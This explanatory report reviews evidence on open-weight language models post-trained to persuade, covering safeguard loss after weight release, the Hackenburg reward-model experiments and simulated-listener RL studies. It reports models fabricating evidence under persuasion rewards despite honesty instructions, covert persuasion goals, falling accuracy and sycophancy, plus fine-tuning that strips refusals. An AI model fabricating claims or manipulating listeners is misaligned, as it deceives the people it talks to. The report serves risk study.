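# Open AI models trained to persuade: the evidence, the evaluations and the controls

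## What changes when a persuasive model runs outside its provider

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can argue for one side of a disputed question in conversation. Most people use them through a company's website or app, and the model stays on the company's computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to an input, so that anyone can copy them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such a model open-weight. The term "open source" implies that more than the weights has been released, but developers of open-weight models usually keep the training data and training process private, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written on behalf of the safety organisation Concordia AI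 and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

A developer builds a model in two stages. Pre-training, which takes most of the computing power, trains it on huge amounts of text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, including which requests it refuses. Anyone who has the weights can do further post-training, for example to make the model more persuasive. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples, such as transcripts of conversations that changed someone's opinion. Another method uses a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's opinion. The trainer can have the first model draft several replies and send only the one with the highest prediction, which leaves the weights unchanged. Or the trainer can use the predictions as scores in reinforcement learning, which changes the weights so that the model produces high-scoring replies more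 often.

### Persuasion and manipulation

A model is not harmful merely because it tries to change people's minds, as teachers, doctors and canvassers do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion broadly as any influence aimed at a person's beliefs or behaviour. Under its definitions, rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons in pursuit of an open goal, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. For example, a chatbot arguing for a sugar tax persuades rationally if it describes a real trial that the listener can look up, but manipulates if it invents the trial.

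Harder cases lie in between. A chatbot could cite only true findings but conceal that somebody set it up to persuade the listener. It would fail Akbulut and colleagues' requirement of transparent goals. It might also count as manipulative for Bengio and colleagues, who define manipulation as changing beliefs or behaviour without the person's full awareness or understanding. Researchers sometimes build this concealment into their experiments. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), for example, instructed the model to get participants to sign a petition without revealing that goal.

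Measuring how much opinions change does not show whether the persuasion was rational or manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive" efficacy. They separately count how often the model uses manipulative tactics, because they hold that manipulation wrongs the listener even when it fails. In training, a reward model that scores replies only by predicted opinion change likewise gives a false claim the same score as a true one with the same predicted effect.

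### Which safeguards survive a download

A company that hosts its own model can combine several safeguards against misuse. How a download affects each one depends mostly on whether it is part of the weights or of the service around them.

During post-training, the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. This changes the model's weights, so a downloaded copy initially declines them too. Tse and colleagues describe safety training as the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. But anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Users who lack the skill to do this can still get a modified model, because one competent team can put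 its copy online for everyone else.

Refusals also cover only some kinds of persuasion. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of the company's Claude models with 600 election-related prompts, half of them harmful and half legitimate. Requests to create campaign content count as legitimate, while Anthropic wants its models to refuse requests for election misinformation and similar content. Someone who wants a model to write ordinary one-sided argument may therefore have no refusal to remove, which is one reason to measure a model's ability to persuade separately from its willingness to try.

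Because usage rules are legal text, a developer can attach them to a download as easily as to an account. Their content varies. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbid customers from generating campaign messages at scale or running public-facing campaign chatbots, but allow help with a speech that a person will deliver. Anthropic used to ban all campaign content, but its *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed the ban to uses that deceive, disrupt democratic processes or involve voter and campaign targeting.

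Many open-weight models come with no such rules. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 106 (21.2%) referred to an acceptable use policy. The count leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, about a fifth of the sample, whose usage policy appears in neither their documentation nor their licences. Permissive licences covered 61.4% of the 500. These licences, borrowed from open-source software, grant broad rights to use, modify and redistribute, and leave little legal room to forbid a purpose.

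Where rules do exist, they are hard to enforce. A licence of this kind rests on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright protects weights at all. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, observe that terms of service can bind at most the parties who deal with the company. A person may get the weights from someone else. The developer also has little means of noticing a breach. Still, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) argues that private companies will probably comply, because a violation exposes them to legal risk. A covert influence operation has much less reason to comply.

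Almost all monitoring is lost when a model runs outside its provider, because monitoring depends on every conversation passing through the provider's computers. Anthropic, for example, runs automated classifiers there to detect possible violations and has a threat intelligence team that investigates coordinated abuse. The developer of a downloaded model never receives the conversations. It can publish a filter with the weights, but Casper and colleagues consider such filters trivial for users to disable. Watermarks and other markers of AI-written text are similarly easy to remove. A social network may still detect a campaign from its posts, but it can't see the instructions behind them.

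For persuasion, the loss of monitoring is probably the most serious, because providers rely on it so much. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would handle persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, which governs its response to severe risks, and would rely on its guidelines for model behaviour, its restrictions on campaigning and its investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* goes further and states that many manipulation risks call for system-level measures, such as post-deployment monitoring, rather than evaluations before release. This plan makes sense for a model that stays on OpenAI's servers, but anyone who publishes a model's weights cannot adopt it.

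A provider can ban accounts only on a service it runs, and bans are imperfect even there. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports banning a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose operators had used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around its block on Russia. The developer cannot cut off someone who runs a downloaded copy. It also cannot slow down a heavy user, push out a better safeguard or withdraw the model, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists all three among the controls a host loses over each downloaded copy. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

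These losses apply to copies that people run themselves. A company that hosts the same open-weight model can filter and log traffic and ban users, as with any other model, for as long as customers keep using its service.

### How to read a persuasive effect

Most studies of persuasion ask participants how far they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines the persuasive effect as the difference in average post-conversation opinion between people the model tried to persuade and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants are assigned to the groups at random, so anything else that might shift answers, such as the day's news or answering twice, should affect both groups about equally and cancel out in the comparison.

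Suppose the treated group averages 49 and the control group 40. The persuasive effect is the difference, 9 points, but this does not mean that 9% of people changed sides. If the conversation moved everyone from 40 to 49, nobody crossed the midpoint of 50. If it instead moved 18% of people from 20 to 70 and left the rest where they were, the average would also rise by 9 points, but 18% would have changed sides. The two averages could be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them how many people changed sides. Hackenburg and colleagues write their effects in "pp", for percentage points, which are easy to misread as percentages of people.

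When the outcome is a yes or a no, an effect in percentage points is the change in the number of people per 100 who say yes. If 49% of the treated group sign a petition and 40% of the control group do, the conversation has produced about 9 extra signatures per 100 people. Relative figures can also confuse readers. If a training method raises a model's effect from 9 points to 12, the gain is 3 points, but a press release could correctly call the new model a third more persuasive.

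The control group matters as much as the scale. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the control participants also chatted with an AI, but about a neutral topic such as recycling, so the comparison removes any effect of simply chatting with an AI. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that already favoured one side, so they measured what the conversation adds to one-sided reading. A model that moved people by the same amount would probably score lower against the slanted cards than against a chat about recycling.

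Studies that use other scales often report standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment with a five-point scale, one standard deviation was about 1.4 points. In field experiments, some participants may also never receive the treatment, because they don't bring up the policy their assistant is ready to argue about. If the conversation moves people by 2 points but only half the treated group has it, the average effect across the whole group is 1 point. The 2-point figure measures the effect of the conversation, while the 1-point figure measures the effect of deploying the assistant.

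### Five claims that need separate evidence

The worry about open models and persuasion combines several claims, and a person could reasonably accept some of them and reject others.

1. Post-training makes a model more persuasive. The best evidence comes from randomised experiments in which some people talk to the trained model and others to the same model without the training. Tests in which a second language model plays the listener are cheaper, but they show directly only what moves a language model.

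2. It does so in small open models. This calls for the same kind of experiment, on models that run on modest hardware. Size affects who could misuse the method. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced groups to misuse them. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that models small enough for a laptop could become highly persuasive, which would let many more people in.

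3. Provider safeguards would otherwise have prevented the use. The relevant evidence is what providers' rules forbid, how reliably their models refuse, and what their investigators catch. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains an instructive case. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. Later that month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without it. The user's reports also mentioned locally deployed models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. So the refusal held and the operation continued. Whether open models filled the gap is unknown, because the wider effort also had hundreds of human staff. And for a use that a provider permits, such as openly partisan campaign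 writing at Anthropic, there is no safeguard to escape in the first place.

4. Laboratory effects carry over to ordinary life. Participants in a survey experiment have agreed to take part and receive payment. Elsewhere people can ignore the chatbot or change the subject, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call it unclear whether people will voluntarily sustain demanding political discussions with an AI. Field experiments test this most directly. Records of real influence campaigns help as well, although they tend to show how many people saw a message and not how many it convinced.

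5. Some control would reduce the harm. Here the evidence consists of attempts to break safeguards built into open models, and of comparisons between ways of releasing or restricting them. A control need not be unbreakable to be useful. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can realistically hope only to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome. The gain then has to outweigh the cost to the researchers, small companies and speakers of less common languages who depend on being able to modify a model freely. If no control passes that test, the danger may still be real, but restricting open models would be the wrong response to it.

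## Experiments on people with models trained to persuade

The best evidence that post-training can make a model more persuasive comes from three large experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. In October 2026, a French team reported a similar but much smaller experiment, and the two studies' results differ on which training method works.

### How the *Science* experiments worked

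Hackenburg and colleagues recruited British adults online between December 2024 and May 2025. They count 76,977 participants across the three studies, but many people took part more than once, so the studies included 42,357 different people.

Each participant first saw a political statement, for example that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They answered three questions about it on a 0–100 scale and explained their view in writing. Then they chatted with a language model instructed to persuade them to agree with the statement, and answered the same questions again. Each participant was randomly assigned one of 707 statements, one of 19 models and a style of argument for the model to use. Most of the control group chatted with an AI about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs.

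The consent form mentioned a possible conversation with an AI, but the models had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. Between 1.7% and 3.5% dropped out before the final questions, slightly more in some groups than in others. Counting the dropouts as people whose opinion had not changed barely affected the main results. The sample was not representative of the UK, but weighting it by age, sex and education to match the census made little difference to the key analyses.

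### Choosing among replies helped, imitation did not

The second study tested persuasion post-training on two open-weight models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B, which have 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (weights).

For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the researchers trained each Llama model to imitate about 9,000 unusually persuasive conversations from the first study. For the other method, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations and used it to choose among 12 drafts that the Llama model wrote at each turn. Each participant talked to a version that used one method, both or neither. The table gives the persuasive effect of each version, in points on the 0–100 scale.

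| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasion post-training | 5.93 | 7.64 |
| SFT | 6.72 | 7.81 |
| Reward model | 8.97 | 9.76 |
| SFT and reward model | 9.07 | 9.93 |

Averaged over the two models, the reward model added 2.32 points (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75). SFT added 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The comparison used more than 19,000 conversations, and the upper end of the confidence interval for SFT is 0.69 points, so a shortage of participants does not explain the null result. This kind of SFT probably does little to make these models more persuasive.

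The small model gained most, with its effect rising by 51%, the figure given in the paper's abstract. The reward model made this 8B model about as persuasive as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.55 points in the same study and 8.62 in the next. The small model was also more persuasive than the plain 405B model, which had taken about 50 times as much computing power to train. The strongest models in the experiments were still more persuasive than the small model. GPT-4.5 scored 11.44 points in the same study, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 11.76 in the third.

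### Why the best of twelve replies persuades more

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same message in many ways, some more persuasive than others. Generating several answers and choosing the one that seems most persuasive therefore raises the average effect.

A simplified calculation shows by how much. Suppose that the effects of a model's possible replies follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Among 12 random draws from such a distribution, the largest lies on average about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. Somebody who knew the true effect of every draft would gain that much by picking the best. A reward model has only predictions to go on, so it captures a fraction of this:

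gain = 1.63 × spread × accuracy

Here the spread is the standard deviation of the replies' true effects. The accuracy is the correlation between predicted and true effects, from 0 for pure guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. With made-up values of 2 points for the spread and 0.5 for the accuracy, the gain is 1.63 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.63 points. If the replies are more alike, with a spread of 0.5 points, the gain from the same reward model falls to about 0.41 points. Extra drafts help less and less. The best of 100 drafts lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so writing about eight times as many drafts raises the gain by only about half. This illustration ignores the fact that the real system made a choice at every turn of the conversation.

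The formula helps explain why the method did much less for commercial models, adding an average of 0.63 points across GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that extensive post-training makes these models' replies more uniform, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. Poor predictions by the reward model would also make the gain small. But unfamiliarity with a model's replies probably doesn't explain the results for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The reward model was trained on more conversations with that version than with any other model, yet the method's effect on it was only −0.15 points in the second study and 0.27 in the third.

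This matters for open-weight models because the experiment started with Llama models that had only been pre-trained, and the researchers gave them light, uniform training in conversation. Most people would instead download a chat version with the developer's own post-training, and its replies may be more uniform and more persuasive from the start.

In the first study, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B scored 6.26 points with the researchers' light training, while Alibaba's own chat version of the same model scored 8.68. With about 1,100 people per model, that 2.4-point difference has a margin of error of up to 1.6 points either way. Still, ordinary post-training seems to have raised Qwen's score by about as much as the reward model raised Llama's. Ordinary post-training may therefore have been enough to produce part of the small model's 3-point gain. The experiments did not test a reward model on Meta's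 or Alibaba's chat versions.

Hackenburg and colleagues consider their estimate of the gain from this method a likely lower bound. The reward model chose only among replies that followed the same instructions about how to argue. They point out that replies written under different instructions would vary more, so choosing among those could produce a larger gain.

### Size, instructions and personal information

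The experiments also varied several things unrelated to persuasion post-training, so readers can compare the reward model with cheaper or more familiar ways of making a model persuasive.

| Change | Added persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Reward model, both Llama models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| SFT, both Llama models | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Ten times the training computation | 1.59 |
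| Instructions to stress facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same light training. The smallest, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, moved people by only 1.24 points, and one with 4 billion moved them by 3.07. The evidence that a small model can become a strong persuader comes from a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers did not try a reward model with the tiniest models, so it is unknown whether one could make them much more persuasive.

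Among the commercial models, size made no reliable difference. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, but the newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive, which is more than the researchers' fitted curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in training computation. This was the largest gain from post-training in these experiments, and it came from a routine update to a closed model. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed in post-training, so it's impossible to say whether the increase was intended or a side effect.

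Telling a model how to argue was the simplest way to make it more persuasive. Each model received one of eight sets of instructions. Those that stressed facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain request to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length, and moral reframing, which ties the argument to the listener's own values, both did worse than the plain request. These techniques come from research on human campaigning, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people may use them better than language models do.

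Instructions of this kind increased persuasion about as much as the reward model did. Anyone can type them at no cost, and they also work on closed models unless the model refuses. This weakens the case that persuasion post-training is what makes open-weight models worrying, because the training adds to an effect that users can largely get by prompting.

To personalise their arguments, the models received each listener's initial opinion and written explanation of it, and in some conditions also details such as age, education and political party. No method of personalisation increased persuasion by more than one point, so a campaign would lose little by sending the same chatbot to everybody.

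### What the small-model result requires

Beckwith's *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, the press release for the *Science* article, opens by claiming that even small, open-source chatbots can be effective political persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues go further, concluding that actors with "limited computational resources" could train and deploy highly persuasive systems and so bypass the safeguards of the largest commercial models. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second.

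SFT changed the Llama models' weights but produced no significant gain. The method that worked left those weights unchanged and used a separate reward model to score draft replies. Anyone sharing the more persuasive system would therefore have to share both models, and the reward model was not open. It was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, so its weights stayed with OpenAI, and every draft had to be sent to OpenAI for scoring before the participant saw a reply. Hosted fine-tuning matters as a point of control because OpenAI could in principle have cut off access to the reward model, which made the system more persuasive.

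An operator could try to avoid this by training an open-weight model as the reward model. They could also use the reward model's predictions in reinforcement learning, so that the finished model would work without the reward model. Both seem feasible, but these experiments tested neither.

The method also saves less computation than it appears to. Writing 12 drafts with an 8B model takes roughly as much computation as writing one reply with a 96B model, and GPT-4o then has to assess all 12. Having GPT-4o write the reply itself may well take less computation, and according to these results it would persuade about as well. The method makes sense mainly for someone whose request GPT-4o would refuse.

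Human participants are probably the greater obstacle. At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations come to about 8,400 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. If participants earned £10 an hour, an assumed rate, their pay for the conversations alone would be about £84,000. The questionnaires before and after would add to this, and the reward model could not have learned anything about persuasion without them. (The main text of the paper attributes all these conversations to GPT-4o, while the supplement describes them as the complete set from the first study, which used several models. The supplement is probably right, since its tables list only about 33,000 persuasive conversations with GPT-4o in that study.)

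A smaller set of conversations might be enough. The researchers trained the reward model on the full set, so the results do not show how the gain depends on its size. They have published their code and aggregate results but withheld the conversations to protect participants' privacy, so anyone who copies the method has to gather new data or find a substitute for human listeners. A government or a large company could easily afford this, but an individual with a laptop probably could not until somebody publishes a trained reward model.

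It is also unclear how long the extra persuasion lasts. The researchers contacted people again a month after the first study, which included no persuasion post-training. The effect of talking to GPT-4o had fallen from 8.80 points to 3.17, and the effect of only reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o had fallen from 6.05 to 3.00. A large part of the effect remained, but conversation had lost almost all of its initial advantage over a short text. The reward model's 2 or 3 extra points could fade in the same way.

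### More claims and less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of what the models told people. They used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, the ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

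The researchers call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its information density, and they see it as a key reason why some models and instructions persuade better. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.30 points in the persuasive effect. They infer that AI could surpass even elite human persuaders because it can produce information so quickly, though they did not compare it with any. The evidence that more claims cause more persuasion is less direct than a randomised result, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, which changed more than the number of claims. A more authoritative tone, for example, could explain part of the increase.

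Most of the reward model's gain in persuasion probably came from something other than the number of claims, perhaps from a better choice of them. The reward model raised the number of claims in the Llama conversations by 1.15 on average. At 0.30 points per claim, this accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added, though the rate comes from comparisons between instructions and may not carry over exactly.

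Changes that made models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate. Using the reward model lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The share was 12.53 points lower in the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than in the August 2024 version. The March 2025 version's share was 62% when its instructions stressed facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. But SFT on persuasive conversations raised the Llama models' accuracy by 4.89 points without making them less persuasive.

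Switching from GPT-4o to a small open-weight model affects accuracy more than adding the reward model does. In the second study, 71% of the plain 8B model's claims were accurate, compared with 80% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The most extreme figures come from combining everything that worked. The researchers used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of model, instructions, personalisation and post-training. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. They contained 22.5 claims each, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%. (The July 2025 preprint gives 29.7%, a figure that still circulates.)

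These numbers are not a reliable forecast for open-weight models. Under the fact-heavy instructions, models in the second study, including both Llamas, averaged about 9 claims per conversation. The commercial models in the third study averaged almost 22, so most of the 500 conversations probably involved commercial models.

None of this shows that false claims persuade better than true ones. In the second study, the researchers told Llama 405B to use fabricated information. Its estimated persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower than with the ordinary fact-heavy instructions, a difference that chance could explain. But this was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.51 points. In the more informative comparison across all conditions, a larger number of inaccurate claims was never associated with significantly more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the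 total number of claims.

The UK's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests a possible explanation for the inaccuracy in *How do AI models persuade?*. A model that makes more and more claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to less reliable ones. If so, the inaccuracy is a side effect of making so many claims and contributes little to the persuasion. Stronger training, such as reinforcement learning, could change this by making a model fabricate more often. Choosing among 12 drafts can favour a false claim only if the model has already written one.

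### A smaller experiment in which SFT worked

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found a different result for SFT. They asked 835 Americans to read texts on ten divisive questions, such as whether Washington, DC should become a state and whether the penny should stay in circulation. Participants gave their opinion before and after each text.

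One group read neutral texts, and another read arguments by GPT-4. The other three groups read arguments by different versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The first version was trained on text from conspiracy websites. The second also went through supervised fine-tuning on persuasive arguments. The third went through both of these stages and then preference optimisation, which uses pairs of arguments for the same claim and adjusts the model's weights to favour the one that had moved people more. All the models were given information about the reader and could adapt their arguments to it.

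| Text | Average opinion change (study's own scale) |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Llama 8B, conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| The same, plus persuasive SFT | 0.178 |
| The same, plus preference optimisation | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Persuasive SFT raised the average change by 0.30 standard deviations, while preference optimisation added almost nothing (0.03 standard deviations). Dalmiere and colleagues present the SFT result as consistent with the earlier experiments on 76,977 participants, but those experiments found no significant gain from SFT.

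The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that the two studies applied SFT to different starting models. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model that had just been trained to hold ordinary conversations and could already shift people's views by almost 6 points. Dalmiere and colleagues used one that had just been trained on conspiracy websites, which is poor preparation for arguing about topics such as the penny. SFT on well-made arguments may have mostly repaired the damage from that training. Their experiment had no group that read texts by Llama 8B without the conspiracy training, so it can't show whether the final model was more persuasive than the one anybody can download.

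The format may also matter, because one study used conversations and the other used finished texts. Evidence on how much format changes persuasion is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were about 3 to 3.6 points more persuasive than short written messages from the same models. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* also suggests that conversation may have an advantage. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

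In an earlier experiment on single messages, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that persuasiveness soon stops increasing much with model size, and that larger models' advantage may come from writing more coherently and consistently. If a short text persuades mainly by being coherent and on topic, SFT on good arguments could teach a weak model most of what it needs. Imitating old transcripts may help less in a conversation, where the model also has to answer objections it has not seen before.

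The SFT comparison by Dalmiere and colleagues also calls for caution because it involves only 339 people, so its estimate of 0.30 standard deviations has a rough 95% range of 0.09 to 0.51. They did not preregister their analysis, which they describe as an oversight. Their d also looks larger than it would for a single issue, because they averaged each person's opinion change over ten issues, which reduces random variation and therefore the standard deviation they divide by.

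Some of their other results are odd. GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, even though it had personal information and instructions to persuade. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of about 6 points from one short message by GPT-4o. A supplementary analysis puts GPT-4 at 0.127 above the neutral text for readers with a typical starting opinion, which is hard to reconcile with almost identical averages in two randomly assigned groups.

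The result for preference optimisation is even weaker evidence. With about 175 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of roughly 0.24 standard deviations, which is close to the benefit of SFT. The researchers also took the pairs of arguments from the collection they had already used for SFT, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. The result doesn't contradict the success of the reward model, which learned from tens of thousands of new conversations and chose replies for the particular person in the conversation.

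The *Science* result on SFT deserves more weight in judging the risk from open-weight models, because the study had far more participants and a more natural baseline. But it covers only one way of selecting conversations to imitate and two models with the same light training. Applying SFT to an ordinary chat version of Llama 8B and testing the model in both conversation and writing would show whether the baseline or the format explains the disagreement.

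## Training experiments with simulated listeners

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs new conversations at every step, because the model's arguments change as it trains. Gathering them from people could cost several times as much as the single batch of conversations used to train the *Science* reward model. Some research groups therefore use a second language model as the listener and prompt it to report how strongly it believes the claim. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, describe human studies as often costly and noisy. A simulated listener needs only computing power, and researchers can give it the same argument many times from the same starting point.

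### The belief-shift score

The simplest way to score such a conversation is by the change in the listener's stated belief:

belief shift = final belief − initial belief

The listener's belief is usually a probability between 0 and 1. For example, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated trial in which the listener began with a 0.10 probability that the defendants were guilty. It reported 0.35 after the prosecutor's first speech and 0.82 after the second. The belief shift up to that point was 0.82 − 0.10 = 0.72. The shift could not have exceeded 0.90, because a probability cannot rise above 1.

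This score is calculated without a control group, unlike the persuasive effect in experiments on people. Part of the 0.72 may therefore come from the evidence itself, which would have moved the listener however the prosecutor presented it. The score also measures only the beliefs that the listener's outputs express. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) likewise considers only expressed beliefs, and leaves open whether language models have beliefs at all.

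Some earlier work trained models on popularity instead. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Singh, Singla and colleagues collected about 1.6 million pairs of similar tweets in which one had received more likes than the other. Most pairs came from the same company and were posted within 45 days of each other. They fine-tuned an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters to rewrite the less popular tweet, and it outscored GPT-4. But the rewrites were scored by another language model trained on the same collection, and people can like a tweet without changing their minds. The study is mainly of historical interest, as an early sign that targeted training might make up for a model's small size.

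### Small models improve, but the listener matters more

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used RL to train Llama 3.2 3B against a listener played by Llama 3.1 8B. The listener gave its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Over three rounds of argument, the untrained model moved the listener's position by an average of 0.21 points and the trained model by 0.38. Training nearly doubled the shift, but GPT-4o moved the position by 0.62 points without such training, and DeepSeek-R1 moved it by 1.27.

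The choice of listener made a much bigger difference. When Mistral 7B played the listener, the untrained 3B model moved it by 1.34 points, more than DeepSeek-R1 had moved Llama. Training raised this to as much as 1.67, so at least some of what the model learned carried over to a listener it had not trained with. But a score that rises sixfold when researchers change the listener is a poor guide to how far a person would move. Cheng and You asked 45 people to review 149 conversations, and the reviews supported the direction and size of the listener's changes, though people can find someone else's change of mind reasonable without being open to it themselves.

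*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement. The researchers trained a 4B Qwen model on scenarios about health, money, work, education and relationships, in which each listener had a hidden reason to resist. The trained model won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the models without this training.

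Their reward combined the outcome of the conversation with its progress. After each turn, the researchers put a few yes-or-no questions to a temporary copy of the listener, such as whether it was now more open to the proposal, and rewarded any rise in the probability of "yes". A version rewarded for the outcome alone won full agreement in only 35.8% of scenarios. Putting too much weight on the questions also lowered the rate of full agreement. One such version raised the listener's measured belief, which was supposed to predict its decision, just as far as the best model did, but won full agreement in only 30.0% of scenarios.

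The trained model usually began by asking about the listener's concerns and then offered concrete plans. It also cited figures and precedents, but in open-ended scenarios like these it is hard to check whether a model has made them up.

### Historical trials and invented evidence

To be able to check for fabrication, Wei and colleagues chose persuasion games that Cheng and colleagues had made from records of trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each game comes with a fixed list of evidence. If the prosecutor states a specific new fact that appears in neither the list nor the case description, it counts as a fabrication.

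The prosecutors were Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, two small open-weight models. A larger Qwen model played the listener, which had to decide whether to convict. It was given three speeches from the prosecutor but never the list of evidence. In the harder version, the listener started with a 0.10 probability of guilt and was instructed to change its mind reluctantly. The researchers trained the prosecutors on 1,121 cases and tested them on another 100. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the shift in the listener's belief.

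Training made both models much more persuasive by this measure. The average belief shift against the stubborn listener rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. The listener's belief in guilt started at 0.10, so the trained models raised it to about 0.96 on average.

The number of fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Nearly every conversation with the stubborn listener contained at least one, compared with 73% of conversations when a model trained against a neutral listener that started at 0.50. In a case about the theft of a sailor's clothes, the real evidence included a constable's testimony that he had found them under a bed. The trial took place before the First World War, but the trained 4B model invented a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a pub, with times to the minute.

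The fabrication also carried over to two games that the models had not trained on. In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient. The 8B model's fabrications more than doubled in these games.

Nobody had asked the prosecutor to fabricate evidence, and its instructions even asked it to be honest about what it presented. But the listener's instructions made fabrication unusually effective. They warned that the prosecutor might leave evidence out, then stated that any evidence it revealed was always true. The listener therefore had an explicit reason to believe claims it had no way to check.

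The same Qwen model that played the listener also counted the fabrications, this time with access to the evidence list. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 conversations. However, those conversations came from untrained models and from models that the researchers had penalised for bad tactics, so the reviewers never checked the models that fabricated most. The figure of six fabrications per game is therefore less certain than the increase, which is easy to detect when a model starts inventing confessions.

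### Why the reward cannot recognise honesty

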